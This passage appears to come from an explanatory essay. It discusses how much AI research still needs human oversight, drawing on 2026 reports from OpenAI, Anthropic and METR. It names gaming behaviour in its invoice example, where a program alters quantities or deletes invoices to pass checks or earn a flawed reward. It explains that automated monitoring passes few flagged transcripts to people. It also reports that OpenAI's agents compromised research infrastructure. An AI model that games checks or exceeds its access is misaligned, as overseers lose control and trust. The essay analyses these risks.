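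The firm could add its check that the quantity times the unit price equals the total. No unit price can pass this check for the invoice with quantity 0, so the program would have to change the quantity or the total, or delete the invoice. The firm can forbid each of these in turn, but the prohibitions contain no information about why the quantity is 0.

### Where the right answer could come from

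The missing facts often exist somewhere, and a person on call at night is only one way to get them:

| What the program needs to know | Where it could find out |
|---|---|
| How many units the customer ordered and received | The order system and a scan of the delivery note |
| Whether the charge has units at all | A price list that marks flat charges |
| Whether the customer cancelled | A log of cancellations, or an automatic message to the customer |
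| How long the work took | The timesheet, before the database rounds it |
| Whether a cancelled order carries a fee | The contract, or a rule that the owner wrote in advance |

Suppose the order shows 10 units, the delivery scan shows 10, and the price list gives 12 for each. Ten times 12 is 120, which matches the total, so the program can safely correct the quantity without asking anyone. If the scan shows only 8, the records don't match, and the program should hold the invoice until morning, when a clerk can deal with it. This costs much less than a night shift.

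The firm might also reward the program for invoices that customers pay without complaint, which is closer to what it wants than an absence of exceptions. But this measure would tend to miss undercharging, because a customer who owes 120 and receives an invoice for 12 is unlikely to object. The firm would also need to check invoices against its own records of what it delivered.

People supply most of these records in advance, when they scan a note or write a price list. The last row is an exception if the owner has never decided on a fee, because then no record exists.

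### How much AI research still needs people

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Recursive self-improvement is the idea that models could design and build more capable successors with little human intervention (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026, two companies published self-reported figures on how far they are from this.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

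An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. A one-word hint and a rescue count the same in the figure, and some interventions may not have been necessary. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary.

Anthropic rated its research and development work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a person in the loop. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the results for August:

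| Level | What it means | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or higher | AI does at least large parts under close direction | More than 90% |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI does most of a task from a general request, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works without a person in the loop | None in any area measured |

The share at AL4 was below 1% in February, according to Raj. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March. By either figure, the share grew more than twentyfold within about half a year.

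Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic. About 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and software screened each action before it took effect, blocking about one decision in 47,000. It also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only about 50 of those reached a person, so human review depends heavily on how well the software ranks them.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to confidential research and unreleased models for 11 weeks. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thought AI accounted for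 perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was unsure. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

This is better evidence than the companies' own reports, but outsiders can't check all of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

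### The case that the need will shrink

The strongest argument is how AI systems have improved over time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the benchmark 15 months later. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 on tasks of several lengths. Researchers there also ask other teams for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding office hours for those requests.

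Better models speed up work on their successors, so progress could also accelerate. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but wrote this as her own opinion, without having seen the unredacted report. Whether the acceleration will compound is uncertain, because the extrapolation starts from about one year of data at one company. However, METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year, so one can't simply dismiss the extrapolation. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, partly because nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

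### The case that part of it remains

When agents get faster, people become the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a constraint at Anthropic. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its parts. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, and an agent writes it ten times as fast, the total falls from ten hours to 2 hours 48 minutes, a 3.6-fold speedup. Even if writing took no time, the two-hour review would limit the speedup to fivefold.

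A similar limit may partly explain a gap in METR's evidence. Anthropic's staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models improved only about twice as fast. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, and the productivity estimate comes from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

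According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This shows that human attention is scarce, but not that the input is always valuable. An agent waiting all night for someone to click "approve" adds as much to the figure as one waiting just as long for a difficult decision. The share of sessions people spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, so automation has also created new work.

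These bottlenecks may not last, since software can learn to review code and agents can learn to ask for help less often. Choosing goals may depend on people for longer. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write, but this is limited evidence that people do the planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. And according to Fortune, the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would set its own research questions.

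In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. For a system rewarded only for research progress, those two weeks would be a loss. Such a system could learn to pause in these cases if its designers also rewarded caution, but they would first have to decide how much progress they were willing to give up.
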